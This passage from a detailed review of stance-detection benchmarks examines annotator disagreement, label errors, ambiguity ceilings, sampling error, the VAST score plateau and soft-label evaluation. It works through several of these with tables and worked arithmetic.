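Zhang tested this idea by having the three graduate students label parts of each attitude as well as the overall stance, using the same 60 texts for each of the five targets. A language model read the texts for each target and suggested recurring aspects of people's attitudes, which Zhang calls dimensions. The research team then settled on three per target. For Joe Biden, these were electoral momentum, concerns about health and competence, and policy. For school closures, they were health and safety, equity and access, and criticism of government and policy.

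The students could mark a dimension "not applicable" if the text did not address it. The table shows their agreement, measured with AC1.

| Target | Overall label | Average of three dimensions | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| School closures | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Anthony Fauci | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Legalization of abortion | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
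| Joe Biden | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Annotators agreed more on each of the 15 dimensions than on the corresponding overall label. The gap was largest for school closures, which involve health, education and government, and smallest for Biden. Zhang takes this as evidence that annotators see the parts of an attitude in much the same way and disagree mostly when they combine them.

### Other explanations for the gap

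The option to mark a dimension "not applicable" makes the comparison uneven. Zhang left those answers out of the dimension scores, but the overall label had no such option, so every text counted toward its score. If one student marked a dimension *against* and another marked it "not applicable", the pair did not count as a disagreement, even though annotators disagree most often about whether a text takes a side at all. Zhang does not report how many answers were excluded.

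In P-Stance, excluding the *none* label from the calculation raised average alpha by 0.21, even though annotators answered no new questions about dimensions. That gain is about as large as Zhang's gap for Fauci and larger than the gaps for abortion and Biden, although the two studies used different coefficients and texts.

The carbon tax tweet also shows a problem with the choice of dimensions. The three dimensions for climate change were impact on biodiversity, government and policy, and public awareness and activism. None of them covers acceptance of the science, which is half of the conflict in the tweet. All three students could mark the tweet *against* on policy and "not applicable" on the other two dimensions. They would then agree on every dimension only because nobody had asked them about the science, and they would still disagree on the overall label.

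Some of the other dimensions are hardly parts of a stance. An annotator can judge whether a tweet is positive about Biden's electoral momentum without deciding whether its author supports him. The language model also proposed the dimensions from the same texts that the students labelled, so it may have favoured subjects that the texts mention explicitly. Annotators might agree closely on narrow questions about such subjects even if combining the answers into an overall stance were easy.

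The lack of a *neither* option for the SemEval texts probably affected the climate change result most, since more than a third of the original climate tweets have *neither* as their gold label. If the sample contained the same share of these tweets and pairs of students agreed on them half the time, the students' raw agreement on the remaining tweets would be about 82 percent, compared with 71 percent for the whole sample. Average agreement on the dimensions was 87 percent, so the gap would shrink from 16 points to about 5.

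The sample is also small. For Biden, the reported agreement on the overall label means that the students disagreed on only about six of the 60 texts, so a few tweets could account for a difference of 0.08. Zhang's significance test treats the 15 comparisons as independent, but the three comparisons for each target share one overall label score. If either result were equally likely for each target, the dimensions would score higher than the overall label on all five targets by luck about 1 time in 32. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the reported probability of less than 1 in 1,000 suggests, and neither calculation shows why the dimensions scored higher.

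Most of these objections do not weaken the contrast in overall agreement between school closures and Fauci, because the students had a neutral option for both targets and the comparison does not use the dimensions. The contrast also fits what Joseph and colleagues found with lockdowns, another pandemic policy with many parts. For school closures, the gap of 0.49 between the overall label and the dimensions is too large to be explained by a few unrepresentative texts, although the excluded answers might account for much of it.

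The results don't establish that annotators disagree because they weigh the parts differently. A more direct test would use texts where all the annotators agree that the author supports one part and opposes another. If Zhang is right, the annotators should disagree about the overall label much more often on those texts than on texts where the author takes the same stance on every part. Zhang collected the labels needed for this comparison but does not report it.

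Zhang also suggests that many of the tweets SemEval discarded for low agreement had conflicting parts. This is possible, but the study did not examine those tweets, and Mohammad and colleagues thought poor annotation might explain the low agreement on some of them.

### Labelling only explicit stance

Caceres-Wright and colleagues propose to avoid much of the ambiguity by forbidding annotators from inferring a stance. They call a stance explicit if the text mentions the target and unambiguously expresses a view of it. Under their rules, a tweet that doesn't mention the target is "not relevant", and a tweet that mentions it without a clear view is "neutral". "I love Trump" is therefore explicit support for Trump, while "I hate Kamala Harris" is not relevant to him. They argue that these labels should depend less on the date and on how a team sets up the task.

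In one study, three of the researchers labelled tweets about 13 politicians from the 2020 presidential race, with about 100 tweets for each. They followed a rule against guessing a tweet's stance on a politician from its views on allies or rivals. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 across the politicians, which was lower than they had expected. When they left out tweets whose gold label was neutral, the range rose to 0.56 to 0.91. Even with the rule, the annotators still had to decide whether a view was clear enough to count.

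Annotators sometimes disagreed even about whether a tweet mentioned a politician. Some counted a hashtag such as #YangGang at the end of a tweet as a mention of Andrew Yang, and others did not. Alpha for this question was 0.56 for Yang and 0.55 for Trump. For Biden it was −0.01, but this is probably due to skewed answers, since nearly all the tweets mentioned him.

Caceres-Wright and colleagues did not label the same tweets with inference allowed, so their study cannot show whether the explicit rule improves agreement. In a rough comparison with P-Stance, which also covers Trump, Biden and Bernie Sanders in the 2020 race, agreement was lower under the explicit rule. Average alpha for the three politicians was 0.49, compared with 0.60 in P-Stance. Without neutral tweets, the averages were 0.73 and 0.81. But the strict screening of P-Stance annotators may explain the difference.

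The best evidence for the proposal is still the near-perfect agreement Joseph and colleagues found when both annotators were very confident. But the annotators themselves decided which tweets were explicit, so the result covers only tweets that both considered clear. A labelling rule must also deal with tweets that look explicit to one person and doubtful to another.

The rule also excludes much of the text. Most of SemEval's abortion tweets don't name the target, so they would probably count as not relevant. Annotators could no longer infer a stance on Trump from the Jeb Bush tweet. Caceres-Wright and colleagues accept that people seldom state a stance explicitly, and that a system limited to explicit statements will miss many stances.

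This loss would affect opposition more than support, because the SemEval tweets express opposition indirectly much more often. A researcher who counted only explicit statements could therefore conclude that a target was more popular than the full set of tweets suggests.

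## What ambiguous labels do to an accuracy score

A model with 78 percent accuracy disagrees with the gold label on 22 percent of items, but some of those disagreements come from label errors or ambiguous texts rather than the model's mistakes. Simple arithmetic can roughly correct a score for label errors, but ambiguity is harder to correct for because an ambiguous item has no correct answer.

### When the gold label is wrong

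Suppose a benchmark has three labels and a share *e* of its gold labels is wrong. A model gives the right answer on a share *a* of the items, and does equally well on correctly labelled and mislabelled ones. When it is wrong, it picks each of the two wrong labels equally often. The model can then match the gold label in two ways. It can be right on a correctly labelled item, or it can be wrong on a mislabelled item and happen to choose the same wrong label:

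observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/2

If 10 percent of the gold labels are wrong and the model scores 78 percent, its true accuracy *a* is (0.78 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 86 percent. The label errors lower its score by about eight points. A perfect model would score 90 percent with these labels.

Under these assumptions, label errors lower the score of every model that does better than guessing. They also shrink the gaps between models without changing the ranking, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 8.5. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result, that accuracy against pooled human labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the true labels.

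The assumption that the model's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes is weak, because a classifier trained on the same team's labels can learn to repeat that team's errors. Suppose a second model is right on 84 percent of the correctly labelled items. On the mislabelled ones, it repeats the wrong gold label half the time and gives the right label 40 percent of the time. Its observed accuracy is 80.6 percent and its true accuracy is 79.6 percent. It scores more than two points higher than the first model on the benchmark, although its true accuracy is six points lower. If nothing is known about how the two kinds of mistake overlap, a score of 78 percent with 10 percent label errors is compatible with any true accuracy from 68 to 88 percent.

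### Relabelling the SemEval tweets

The correction also depends on the share of labels that are wrong, and estimates of that share vary widely. Xiao and colleagues cite an average of 3.3 percent for ten widely used test sets, and an estimate by Garg and Caragea of up to 22.7 percent for SemEval's atheism tweets. Xiao and colleagues also relabelled SemEval tweets themselves and changed 31.7 percent of the labels they checked. If 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, a score of 78 percent would mean a true accuracy of 80 percent. A perfect model could score only 68 percent if the share were 31.7 percent.

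BERT labelled about 74 percent of the SemEval test tweets correctly in Kaushal and colleagues' experiment, so 31.7 percent can't be the rate of independent label errors in the whole test set. Perhaps the relabelled tweets are unusual, or BERT learnt some of the errors from the training data. Xiao and colleagues may also have been answering a different question from the original annotators, judging by how they relabelled the tweets.

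They looked up the people who had written the tweets and collected two more posts by each person, usually from 2015 or 2016. Three annotators then read all three posts and judged the user's stance. They could use a search engine but not a language model. If one post clearly took a side and the other two were unclear, the user got the label for that side. When the annotators disagreed, they looked for more information about the user and talked until they reached a consensus.

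| Target | Tweets | Labels changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 133 | 30 | 22.6% |
| Climate change is a real concern | 114 | 22 | 19.3% |
| Feminist movement | 114 | 50 | 43.9% |
| Legalization of abortion | 130 | 54 | 41.5% |
| All four | 491 | 156 | 31.8% |

(The paper gives 29.3 percent for atheism, but its own counts give 22.6 percent.)

Some of the changes correct label errors. Several tweets in the abortion set carry the hashtag #repealthe8th, which refers to the Eighth Amendment to the Irish constitution. The amendment restricted abortion, so people who wanted to repeal it favoured legalization. SemEval's workers, who all lived in the United States, had marked many of these tweets *against*, which anyone who knows what the hashtag means would agree is wrong.

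Other tweets don't contain enough information to determine the label. All three annotators agreed that one tweet in the abortion set neither mentioned abortion nor gave any clue about it. They still labelled it *against*, as SemEval had, because the user's other posts opposed abortion. A model that reads only the tweet and answers *neither* describes the text correctly but misses the user's stance.

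Xiao and colleagues also tested three language models on the 491 tweets. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Three posts, new labels | Three posts, original labels | One tweet, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 64.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.6 | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| Phi-4 | 79.0 | 61.5 | 60.3 |

Xiao and colleagues take the drop from 92.5 to 64.8 percent as a sign that label errors seriously distort evaluation. But GPT-4o read three posts in that test, while the original workers had read one. The table has no result for the ordinary benchmark task, where a model reads one tweet and is scored against the original label.

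The last column is more informative. GPT-4o recovered the user's stance from a single tweet 69 percent of the time. The original gold labels, which crowd workers also assigned from a single tweet, match the new labels 68 percent of the time. So GPT-4o and the crowd workers did about equally well with the same evidence, and Llama 3 did somewhat better. Much of the 31.7 percent therefore probably reflects information missing from a single tweet rather than careless labelling, so the whole figure should not go into the formula for label error.

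### When no label is right

The formula does not apply to ambiguous items, because *a* is the share of items on which the model gives the true label, and an ambiguous item has no single true label. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues that standard practice assumes a single ground truth and neglects cases where several answers are plausible. Researchers can still ask how stable an ambiguous item's gold label is.

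If 60 percent of all possible annotators would label a tweet *against* and 40 percent would label it *neither*, a panel of eight gives *against* a majority 59 percent of the time, ties 23 percent of the time and gives *neither* a majority 17 percent of the time. The table shows how these percentages change with panel size and the share of annotators who prefer the leading label.

| Prefer the leading label | Eight annotators: confirm it | Tie | Reverse it | Three annotators: confirm it | Reverse it |
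|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 23% | 17% | 65% | 35% |
| 70% | 81% | 14% | 6% | 78% | 22% |
| 80% | 94% | 5% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% | 97% | 3% |

Once four in five people agree on a label, a panel of eight is quite reliable at choosing it. Panels of three, which are common in the later datasets, still choose a different label for one such item in ten.

With eight annotators, SemEval's 60 percent rule would discard the 60/40 tweet only if they tied, so the tweet would stay in the benchmark 77 percent of the time. In 23 percent of those cases, its gold label would be the one fewer people prefer.

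If 250 of the 1,249 test tweets were like this, a model that always chose the more popular label would get about 57 of them wrong and lose 4.5 points of accuracy. New panels of eight annotators would change which tweets it got wrong, but its score would usually change by no more than a point, because the chance reversals mostly cancel out. Changing the instructions could affect the score much more. If new guidelines required annotators to choose *neither* whenever they had doubts, most of the 250 labels would move in the same direction.

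### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) compared annotators with a trained classifier on tweets in 13 languages and proposed that annotator agreement approximates this upper bound. In Albanian and Spanish, the classifier did barely better than chance, and its score was very close to the agreement between annotators.

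A model can beat the rate at which annotators agree with each other by being consistent, without understanding the tweets any better than they do. If 60 percent of annotators would give a tweet one label and 40 percent would give it another, two annotators agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives the more common label agrees with a single annotator 60 percent of the time and with the majority of eight annotators 77 percent of the time, leaving out ties.

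Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this idea in simulations. Two artificial annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple classifier learnt from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58, while the classifier's average F1 against them was 0.67. The researchers then varied the annotators' thresholds and randomness, and hid from the classifier some of the information the annotators used. The classifier still scored higher than the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Most of the exceptions combined missing information with random answers from the classifier. Richie and colleagues also point to 20 real systems, described in six papers, that had scored higher than their annotators' agreement.

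Annotator agreement predicted the classifier's score in the simulations, with a correlation of 0.48. Noisy labels are harder for both annotators and models to match. Older models also tended to score below human agreement because they missed much of the information people use to decide. Together, these patterns could easily make agreement look like a ceiling on model scores.

A trained model can score above the usual rate of agreement between human experts by learning one team's labelling habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes a case involving recordings of brain activity. Experts usually agree on whether a recording is abnormal 82 to 88 percent of the time. Models exceeded this range on a dataset labelled by one team, which the paper attributes to a model's ability to learn a single team's judgement. On a second dataset, where the usual limit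 should apply according to the paper, the models only approached the top of the human range.

Small fine-tuned models can beat stronger prompted ones on stance benchmarks, possibly because fine-tuning teaches them how the annotators labeled ambiguous cases. In *Target-phrase Zero-shot Stance Detection*, Motyka and Piasecki (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder from 2019, on VAST. Its macro-F1 was 81.1, compared with 77.2 for GPT-3.5 with their best prompt. They caution that prompted models cannot learn the annotators' bias, which could matter a lot in a task as subjective as stance detection. A fine-tuned model is trained on thousands of examples of where the annotators drew the line between *neutral* and a weak opinion, while a prompted model has to guess from a sentence or two of instructions.

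Scores above human agreement are therefore possible but hard to interpret. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation*, warns that a classifier that outperforms a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. Foley concluded that a common dataset for detecting controversial topics was exhausted because it could no longer separate good techniques from better ones. Richie and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, abandoning an expensive dataset as soon as a model matches the annotators' agreement. Both concerns are reasonable, since a model can gain the same extra points above human agreement by reading the texts better or by imitating the annotators more closely.

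Accuracy has a ceiling when labels are partly random. A model that has not seen the labels cannot predict which label a particular panel will choose, so its best expected score on the surviving 60/40 tweets is 77 percent. Calculating the ceiling for a whole benchmark requires knowing how disagreement is spread across items, as well as the average agreement.

For SemEval-2016, the fairest human comparison is with the original crowd workers, who matched the gold labels 82 percent of the time. Most papers report F-avg instead of accuracy, so their scores can't be compared directly with this figure.

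### Sampling error and rankings

Scores also vary because a test set is only a sample of the texts that researchers could have used. For an accuracy *p* on *n* items, the usual 95 percent margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 78 percent on SemEval's 1,249 test tweets has a 95 percent margin of error of 2.3 points either way. The same accuracy on VAST's 3,006 test examples has a margin of 1.5 points. F-avg can vary more, especially when it depends on a small class like the 11 climate tweets labelled *against*.

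When two models label the same tweets, only the tweets that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap in accuracy between them. If the models differ in this way on 15 percent of SemEval's test tweets, the gap has to be larger than about two points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the gains reported for new prompting methods on SemEval-2016 are no larger than this. The half point that separated MITRE from pkudblab in the original competition could easily be due to luck.

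These margins are calculated as if every item were independent, although several items may share a target. In their 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues accounted for this by randomly resampling whole targets, with all their examples, 5,000 times and recalculating the gap between Jev and each general-purpose model each time. VAST's test set has 759 targets but ZS-CSD has only 45, so the intervals for ZS-CSD depend on a rather small sample.

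Some of the rankings survive this test:

- On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 are clearly better than Jev, with leads of 15 and 14 points.
- On VAST, GPT-5.6 and Jev are tied, because the interval for their 0.2-point gap includes zero.
- On ZS-CSD, Jev's lead of 1.5 points over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also too small to establish.

Li and colleagues did not test the 1.2-point gap between GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on ZS-CSD. With only 45 targets, it is safest to call a gap that small a tie. The fine-tuned Qwen model leads GPT-5.6 by 1.8 points on VAST, but nobody can test that lead in this way because the answers to individual examples are missing. The intervals also leave out other sources of variation, such as prompt wording and the choice of annotators, so they understate the real uncertainty.

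### Whether errors gather where people disagree

If ambiguous labels explain many apparent mistakes, models should differ from the gold labels most often on items that divide people. Li and Conrad (2024), in *Advancing Annotation of Stance in Social Media Posts*, tested this on 1,000 tweets about a planned citizenship question that the Supreme Court had blocked from the 2020 US census. Ten crowd workers judged each tweet on a slider from −50 (its author opposes the question) to 50 (its author favours it). On a second slider, they judged whether the tweet's author believed that the census would include the question.

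The researchers averaged the ten ratings to get a gold label. An average above 17 counted as *favor*, one below −17 as *oppose*, and anything in between as *neutral*. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings, which was typically between 20 and 25 points. They checked whether language models matched the gold label less often when the ratings were more spread out.

For both questions, models were less likely to label a tweet as people did when the standard deviation of its ratings was higher. The coefficients were −0.044 for opinions and −0.058 for knowledge, and neither is likely to be due to chance. With a coefficient of −0.044, if a model has a 70 percent chance of labelling a tweet as people did, a standard deviation 10 points higher would lower that chance to about 60 percent. Still, the spread of the ratings accounted for little of the variation between tweets.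 Pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one, was only about 0.04 for opinions and 0.06 for knowledge. Li and Conrad conclude that language models do well when human annotators do, but this is only a loose tendency.

Part of even this weak relation may come from averaging the workers' ratings to make the labels. If five workers rate a tweet at 40 and five at −40, the average is zero and the gold label is *neutral*, although nobody thought the tweet was neutral. A model that chose either side would count as disagreeing with people. Averaging can produce such labels exactly where the ratings are most spread out.

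Even the most explicit tweets did not always have obvious labels. Li and Conrad give "Only US citizens should be counted in the census" as an example of an easy tweet, and say workers clearly read it as opposing the citizenship question. Most readers would probably expect its writer to favour the question. Either the paper reports the label backwards, or the workers understood the task differently from how it sounds.

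Niu and Zhang approached the problem from the side of the text. Their index of complexity, SICI, is based on seven scores from 0 to 4 for each pair of text and target. The scores cover:

- whether the text names the target
- whether it is mainly about the target
- how indirectly it expresses a stance
- how much background knowledge it requires
- how much it depends on missing conversation
- how contestable the label is
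- how far its tone differs from its stance

The index combines the average score with the highest one:

SICI = 0.65 × (mean / 4) + 0.35 × (maximum / 4)

SICI includes the maximum score because one severe difficulty can make an otherwise simple text hard to label. A text that scores 4 on one question and 1 on the other six has a SICI of 0.58.

On SemEval-2016, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 86 percent for items with a SICI between 0.1 and 0.2, and 38 percent for items between 0.7 and 0.8. Accuracy did not fall steadily, since it was 42 percent between 0.4 and 0.5 and 57 percent in the next group. Across individual SemEval and VAST items that take a side, the correlation between SICI and whether the model answered correctly was −0.24. This is about as weak as the relation Li and Conrad found, although the group averages make it look much stronger.

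These figures should be treated with caution because GPT-4o-mini both scored the items' complexity and labelled their stance, so the same misunderstandings may have affected both results. Two other language models gave similar complexity scores on a sample of 200 items (alpha = 0.77), but Niu and Zhang did not check the scores against human judgements. The counts are also inconsistent. The groups listed for SemEval contain 1,667 items, although two groups are missing from the list and the paper reports a test set of only 1,249. The list shows 299 items scored above 0.7, with an accuracy of about 38 percent, while another part of the paper reports 187 such items and an accuracy of 58 percent.

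SICI also measures much more than ambiguity. The strongest predictors were the questions about whether the text names the target and whether it is about the target. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 91 percent when the text named the target and 61 percent when the target was least visible. A text can leave out the target and still have a clear stance, as the tweet about "walking incubators" does.

Some of the apparent errors on complex items come from SemEval's instruction to choose the most likely stance. Among the SemEval items that scored 4 on both of those questions, the model answered *neither* for 86 percent, but the gold label was *neither* for only 50 percent. Among such items in VAST, the model answered *neutral* for 96 percent, and the gold label was *neutral* for 97 percent. The model answered similarly on both datasets, but it was nearly always right on VAST, where most of these items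 are random pairs, and often wrong on SemEval, where workers had to guess at a stance.

Niu and Zhang tried 15 prompting methods on the 187 most complex SemEval items. One was the plain prompt, which scored 58.3 percent, and another failed because of a formatting error. None of the other results they report was higher than the plain prompt's. Adding Wikipedia articles gave 57.8 percent and adding worked examples gave 47.1 percent. The worst method had the model stage a debate between cultural camps. It answered *favor* 105 times, although only five items had that gold label, and its accuracy fell to 31 percent.

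With 187 items, the margin of error is about seven points, so the small differences between methods mean little. The plain prompt's result is also less impressive than it looks, because the paper's counts imply that about 95 of the 187 gold labels are *neither*, and a program that always gave that answer would score about 51 percent. Niu and Zhang suggest that many of these texts don't contain enough information to settle the stance. This would explain why more reasoning failed to help, but so would the limits of GPT-4o-mini, which is a small and fairly old model. On items of medium complexity, GPT-4o scored 70 percent, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

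A better check uses difficulties that annotators marked themselves. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,482 replies on X in which both the reply and the post above it include an image. The task is to classify how the reply relates to the post, using seven labels such as *agree*, *disagree* and *elaborates*. Annotators also marked whether each item had any of five difficulties, including meeting the criteria for more than one label.

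Across 12 models, accuracy fell steadily from 76 percent on items with none of the five difficulties to 26 percent on items with all five. Items that fitted several labels made up 11 percent of the dataset and 16 percent of the errors, so the models were wrong on about 62 percent of the ambiguous items and 39 percent of the rest. In a smaller test where models had to explain their answers, language models acting as judges gave high marks to the reasoning behind 8 percent of the wrong answers. Ding and colleagues think that ambiguity between labels may explain some of these.

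Models make more apparent errors on ambiguous items, but five sixths of the errors in *MMDS-Bench* were on items that annotators had not marked as ambiguous, and the relation in the other two studies is weak. Ambiguity therefore can't explain most of the errors recorded in current benchmarks. However, the task in *MMDS-Bench* differs a good deal from labelling a tweet as for or against a politician, so the proportions may not hold for that kind of task.

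### Why scores on VAST have levelled off

Scores have stopped rising most clearly on VAST. GPT-3.5 scored 77.2 with Motyka and Piasecki's best prompt, and GPT-5.6, a far stronger model, scored only 78.1 in 2026. RoBERTa-large's 81.1 is still higher than any score in the 2026 comparison. The labels, the models' limits or the test conditions could explain the plateau.

Ambiguous labels could account for anywhere from a few of the missing 20 points to nearly all of them. VAST reports 75 percent agreement on the examples that people labelled. The estimates here assume that this is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, that each gold label is the majority of three, and that people chose only between *pro* and *con*. If disagreement were spread evenly across examples, about 85 percent of annotators would prefer the leading label on each one, and a model that always chose that label would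 match about 94 percent of these gold labels. But the same agreement would result if annotators were unanimous on half the examples and evenly split on the other half, and the best expected score would then be only 75 percent. Adding the randomly paired *neutral* examples, which make up about a third of the test and are mostly unambiguous, raises the ceiling to 96 percent in the first case and 83 percent in the second.

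Some of VAST's targets make the lower figure easier to believe. Motyka and Piasecki list "healthier" and "a smart investment" among the targets that the program extracted. Every model that Niu and Zhang tested did about as badly as guessing on the target "election", with a macro-F1 between 26 and 34. Being for or against an election has no clear meaning, so annotators may have had to invent an interpretation.

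The inherited labels in the training set are a separate problem, which can lower the scores of fine-tuned models but not prompted ones. When Motyka and Piasecki removed these labels, BERT's score rose from 71.9 to 73.5, even though it trained on half as many examples.

VAST also rewards models for learning its unusual *neutral* class. Motyka and Piasecki counted only 45 test examples in which a comment discusses the target without taking a side. A RoBERTa model trained on the full training set found 10 of them. Missing the other 35 had little effect on its score, because all 45 make up only 1.5 percent of the test. A prompted model may lose points by reading more carefully than the labels require, for example by looking for subtle neutrality or for a remote connection between a comment and a random target.

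Poor reading comprehension seems a less likely explanation. On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 scored 13 points higher than the fine-tuned Qwen model that beat it on VAST, and it rarely confused support with opposition. A model that can follow arguments in Chinese conversations should not find English newspaper comments much harder. The comparison is imperfect because VAST has many more targets and some of its comments may be difficult in other ways.

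Test conditions probably matter too. Changing the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score on VAST from 64.3 to 77.2. Surprisingly, the prompt based on the original annotation task produced the lower score. GPT-5.6 might also score higher with a better prompt or more time to reason. But Li and colleagues tested it the same way on ZS-CSD, where it had a large lead. The conditions would have to lower its score much more on VAST than on ZS-CSD to explain the plateau on their own.

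Errors in older tests also make progress look slower than it was. Two methods gave their models Wikipedia definitions of the targets, but for the randomly paired examples they used the definition of the original target. When Motyka and Piasecki corrected this and reran the methods, one score fell from 74.5 to 67.7 and the other from 77.3 to 73.0. Some of that drop may have other causes, since most of the methods they reran scored lower than originally reported.

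The labels and the convention for *neutral* are therefore the most likely main cause of the plateau. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies had people reread the disputed examples. Researchers could ask a new panel to judge the VAST examples on which GPT-5.6 and a fine-tuned model give different answers, without telling the panel which answer is the gold label. If the panel mostly agreed with GPT-5.6, label errors would be lowering its score. An even split would point to ambiguity, and a clear preference for the gold labels would mean that GPT-5.6 still misclassifies many of the comments.

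## Evaluation that keeps annotator disagreement

Researchers can preserve annotator disagreement by scoring models against soft labels instead of single gold labels. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If five of eight annotators label a tweet *favor* and three label it *against*, its soft label is 62.5 percent *favor* and 37.5 percent *against*.

### Scoring against a soft label

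To be scored this way, a model has to give a probability for each label. Cross-entropy then compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares:

cross-entropy = −Σ p_k × ln q_k

Here p_k is the share of annotators who chose label k, and q_k is the probability the model gave it. Lower scores are better. The table shows three models' scores on the divided tweet. The last column shows what they would have scored if all eight annotators had chosen *favor*.

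| Model | favor | against | Matches the majority | Cross-entropy, 5 to 3 | Cross-entropy, 8 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | no | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Models A and B are equally accurate because both rank *favor* first. A has a much worse cross-entropy because it gave only 1 percent probability to the label that three of the eight annotators chose. B's 0.66 is almost the lowest possible score for this split. C ranks the minority label first, but its cross-entropy is still far better than A's. If all eight annotators had chosen *favor*, however, A would have the best score because it hedged the least.

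Cross-entropy is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. If A had given *favor* 99.99 percent instead of 99, its score would have doubled to 3.45. The absolute gap between the model's probability for *favor* and the annotators' share is less sensitive. It is 0.365 for A and 0.025 for B.

A fine-tuned encoder outputs a probability for each label, but with a prompted model researchers have to either ask it what percentage of annotators would choose each label or run the same prompt many times and count the answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 120 settings, using hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences rather than stance. Stated percentages came closer to the annotators' split in more than 90 percent of the settings. Repeated sampling was usually better at predicting the majority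 label, so the method with the best accuracy may be worse for soft labels.

### How many annotators an item needs

The effect of chance differences between annotator panels depends on the measure. Cross-entropy penalizes the model according to the probability it gave each annotator's answer, then averages the penalties. Chance differences between panels therefore tend to cancel out over a large test set, even with three annotators per item.

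Gaps between probabilities and shares don't cancel out in this way. Suppose 62.5 percent of all possible annotators would label a tweet *favor*, and a model gives exactly that probability. The average gap between the model's probability and a panel's share would still be 0.22 for panels of three, 0.13 for panels of eight and 0.04 for panels of 100, because the shares in smaller panels vary more by chance.

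Small panels are also unreliable for judging a model on a single item. Model A beats model B on this tweet only if every annotator chooses *favor*, which would happen 24 percent of the time with three annotators and 2 percent of the time with eight. About 90 annotators are needed to estimate within 10 percentage points the share of people who would choose *favor*.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) concluded that even five to ten responses per item are too few to compare models reliably with many common metrics. Hardly any public datasets have enough responses to test this directly, so the team simulated large panels based on real ratings, including how offensive or toxic posts were. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item on fewer items could give more reproducible results. The simulations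 used numerical ratings, so the exact numbers may not apply to stance labels.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends the opposite for ranking systems. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. That comparison only went up to two ratings per document, and it takes more than one rating to see whether people disagree about an item. If a benchmark is only meant to rank models, most of the annotation budget can go to more items, but if it is meant to measure disagreement, at least some items need dozens of annotators. SemEval-2016 has at least eight annotators per tweet, and many later stance datasets have three.

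### Training stance models on divided votes

In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) trained stance models on soft labels. Their texts were the top ten news results from Google and Bing for 57 queries on controversial topics. Three crowd workers had labelled each document *pro*, *against*, *neutral* or *not-about*, and their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.35). Muscato and colleagues summarised the long documents with GPT-4 Turbo and dropped any document on which all three workers disagreed, which left 897 documents, including 139 for testing.

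The baselines were the same models trained on majority labels. The table gives all scores as percentages.

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy | F1 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | majority | 36.7 | 33.8 | 40.2 |
| BERT-large | soft | 46.8 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | majority | 56.1 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | soft | 60.4 | 61.9 | 48.8 |

Training on soft labels raised F1 by almost five points for RoBERTa and 13 for BERT. The test set is small, and RoBERTa's gain in accuracy amounts to six documents, which could be due to chance. Muscato and colleagues scored the models against majority labels, so the results suggest that soft labels help a model predict the majority but don't show whether it learnt how the workers' labels were divided.

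They interpret lower confidence as reflecting the task's subjectivity, but confidence fell only for RoBERTa and rose for BERT. RoBERTa's fall may also come partly from how they computed the soft labels. In their example, two workers chose *pro* and one chose *neutral*, and the soft label gives 0.6 to *pro*, 0.2 to *neutral* and 0.1 to each label that nobody chose. These numbers match a softmax of the vote counts. By the same formula, a label that all three workers chose would get only 0.87, so the models would have learnt to be unsure even where the workers agreed.

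After soft-label training, RoBERTa was right 60 percent of the time with an average confidence of 49 percent. It had become underconfident by the usual standard of calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. But that standard has little to do with annotator disagreement. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item whose majority label has 60 percent of the votes. A model that predicts that label with 100 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses the disagreement.

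Muscato and colleagues also replaced the workers with three small open language models, which all chose the same label for only 11 percent of the documents. Stance models trained on these labels had an F1 of 19, about the same as giving every document the most common label, so disagreement among small language models was evidently a poor substitute for disagreement among people.

### Second choices in SCRum-9

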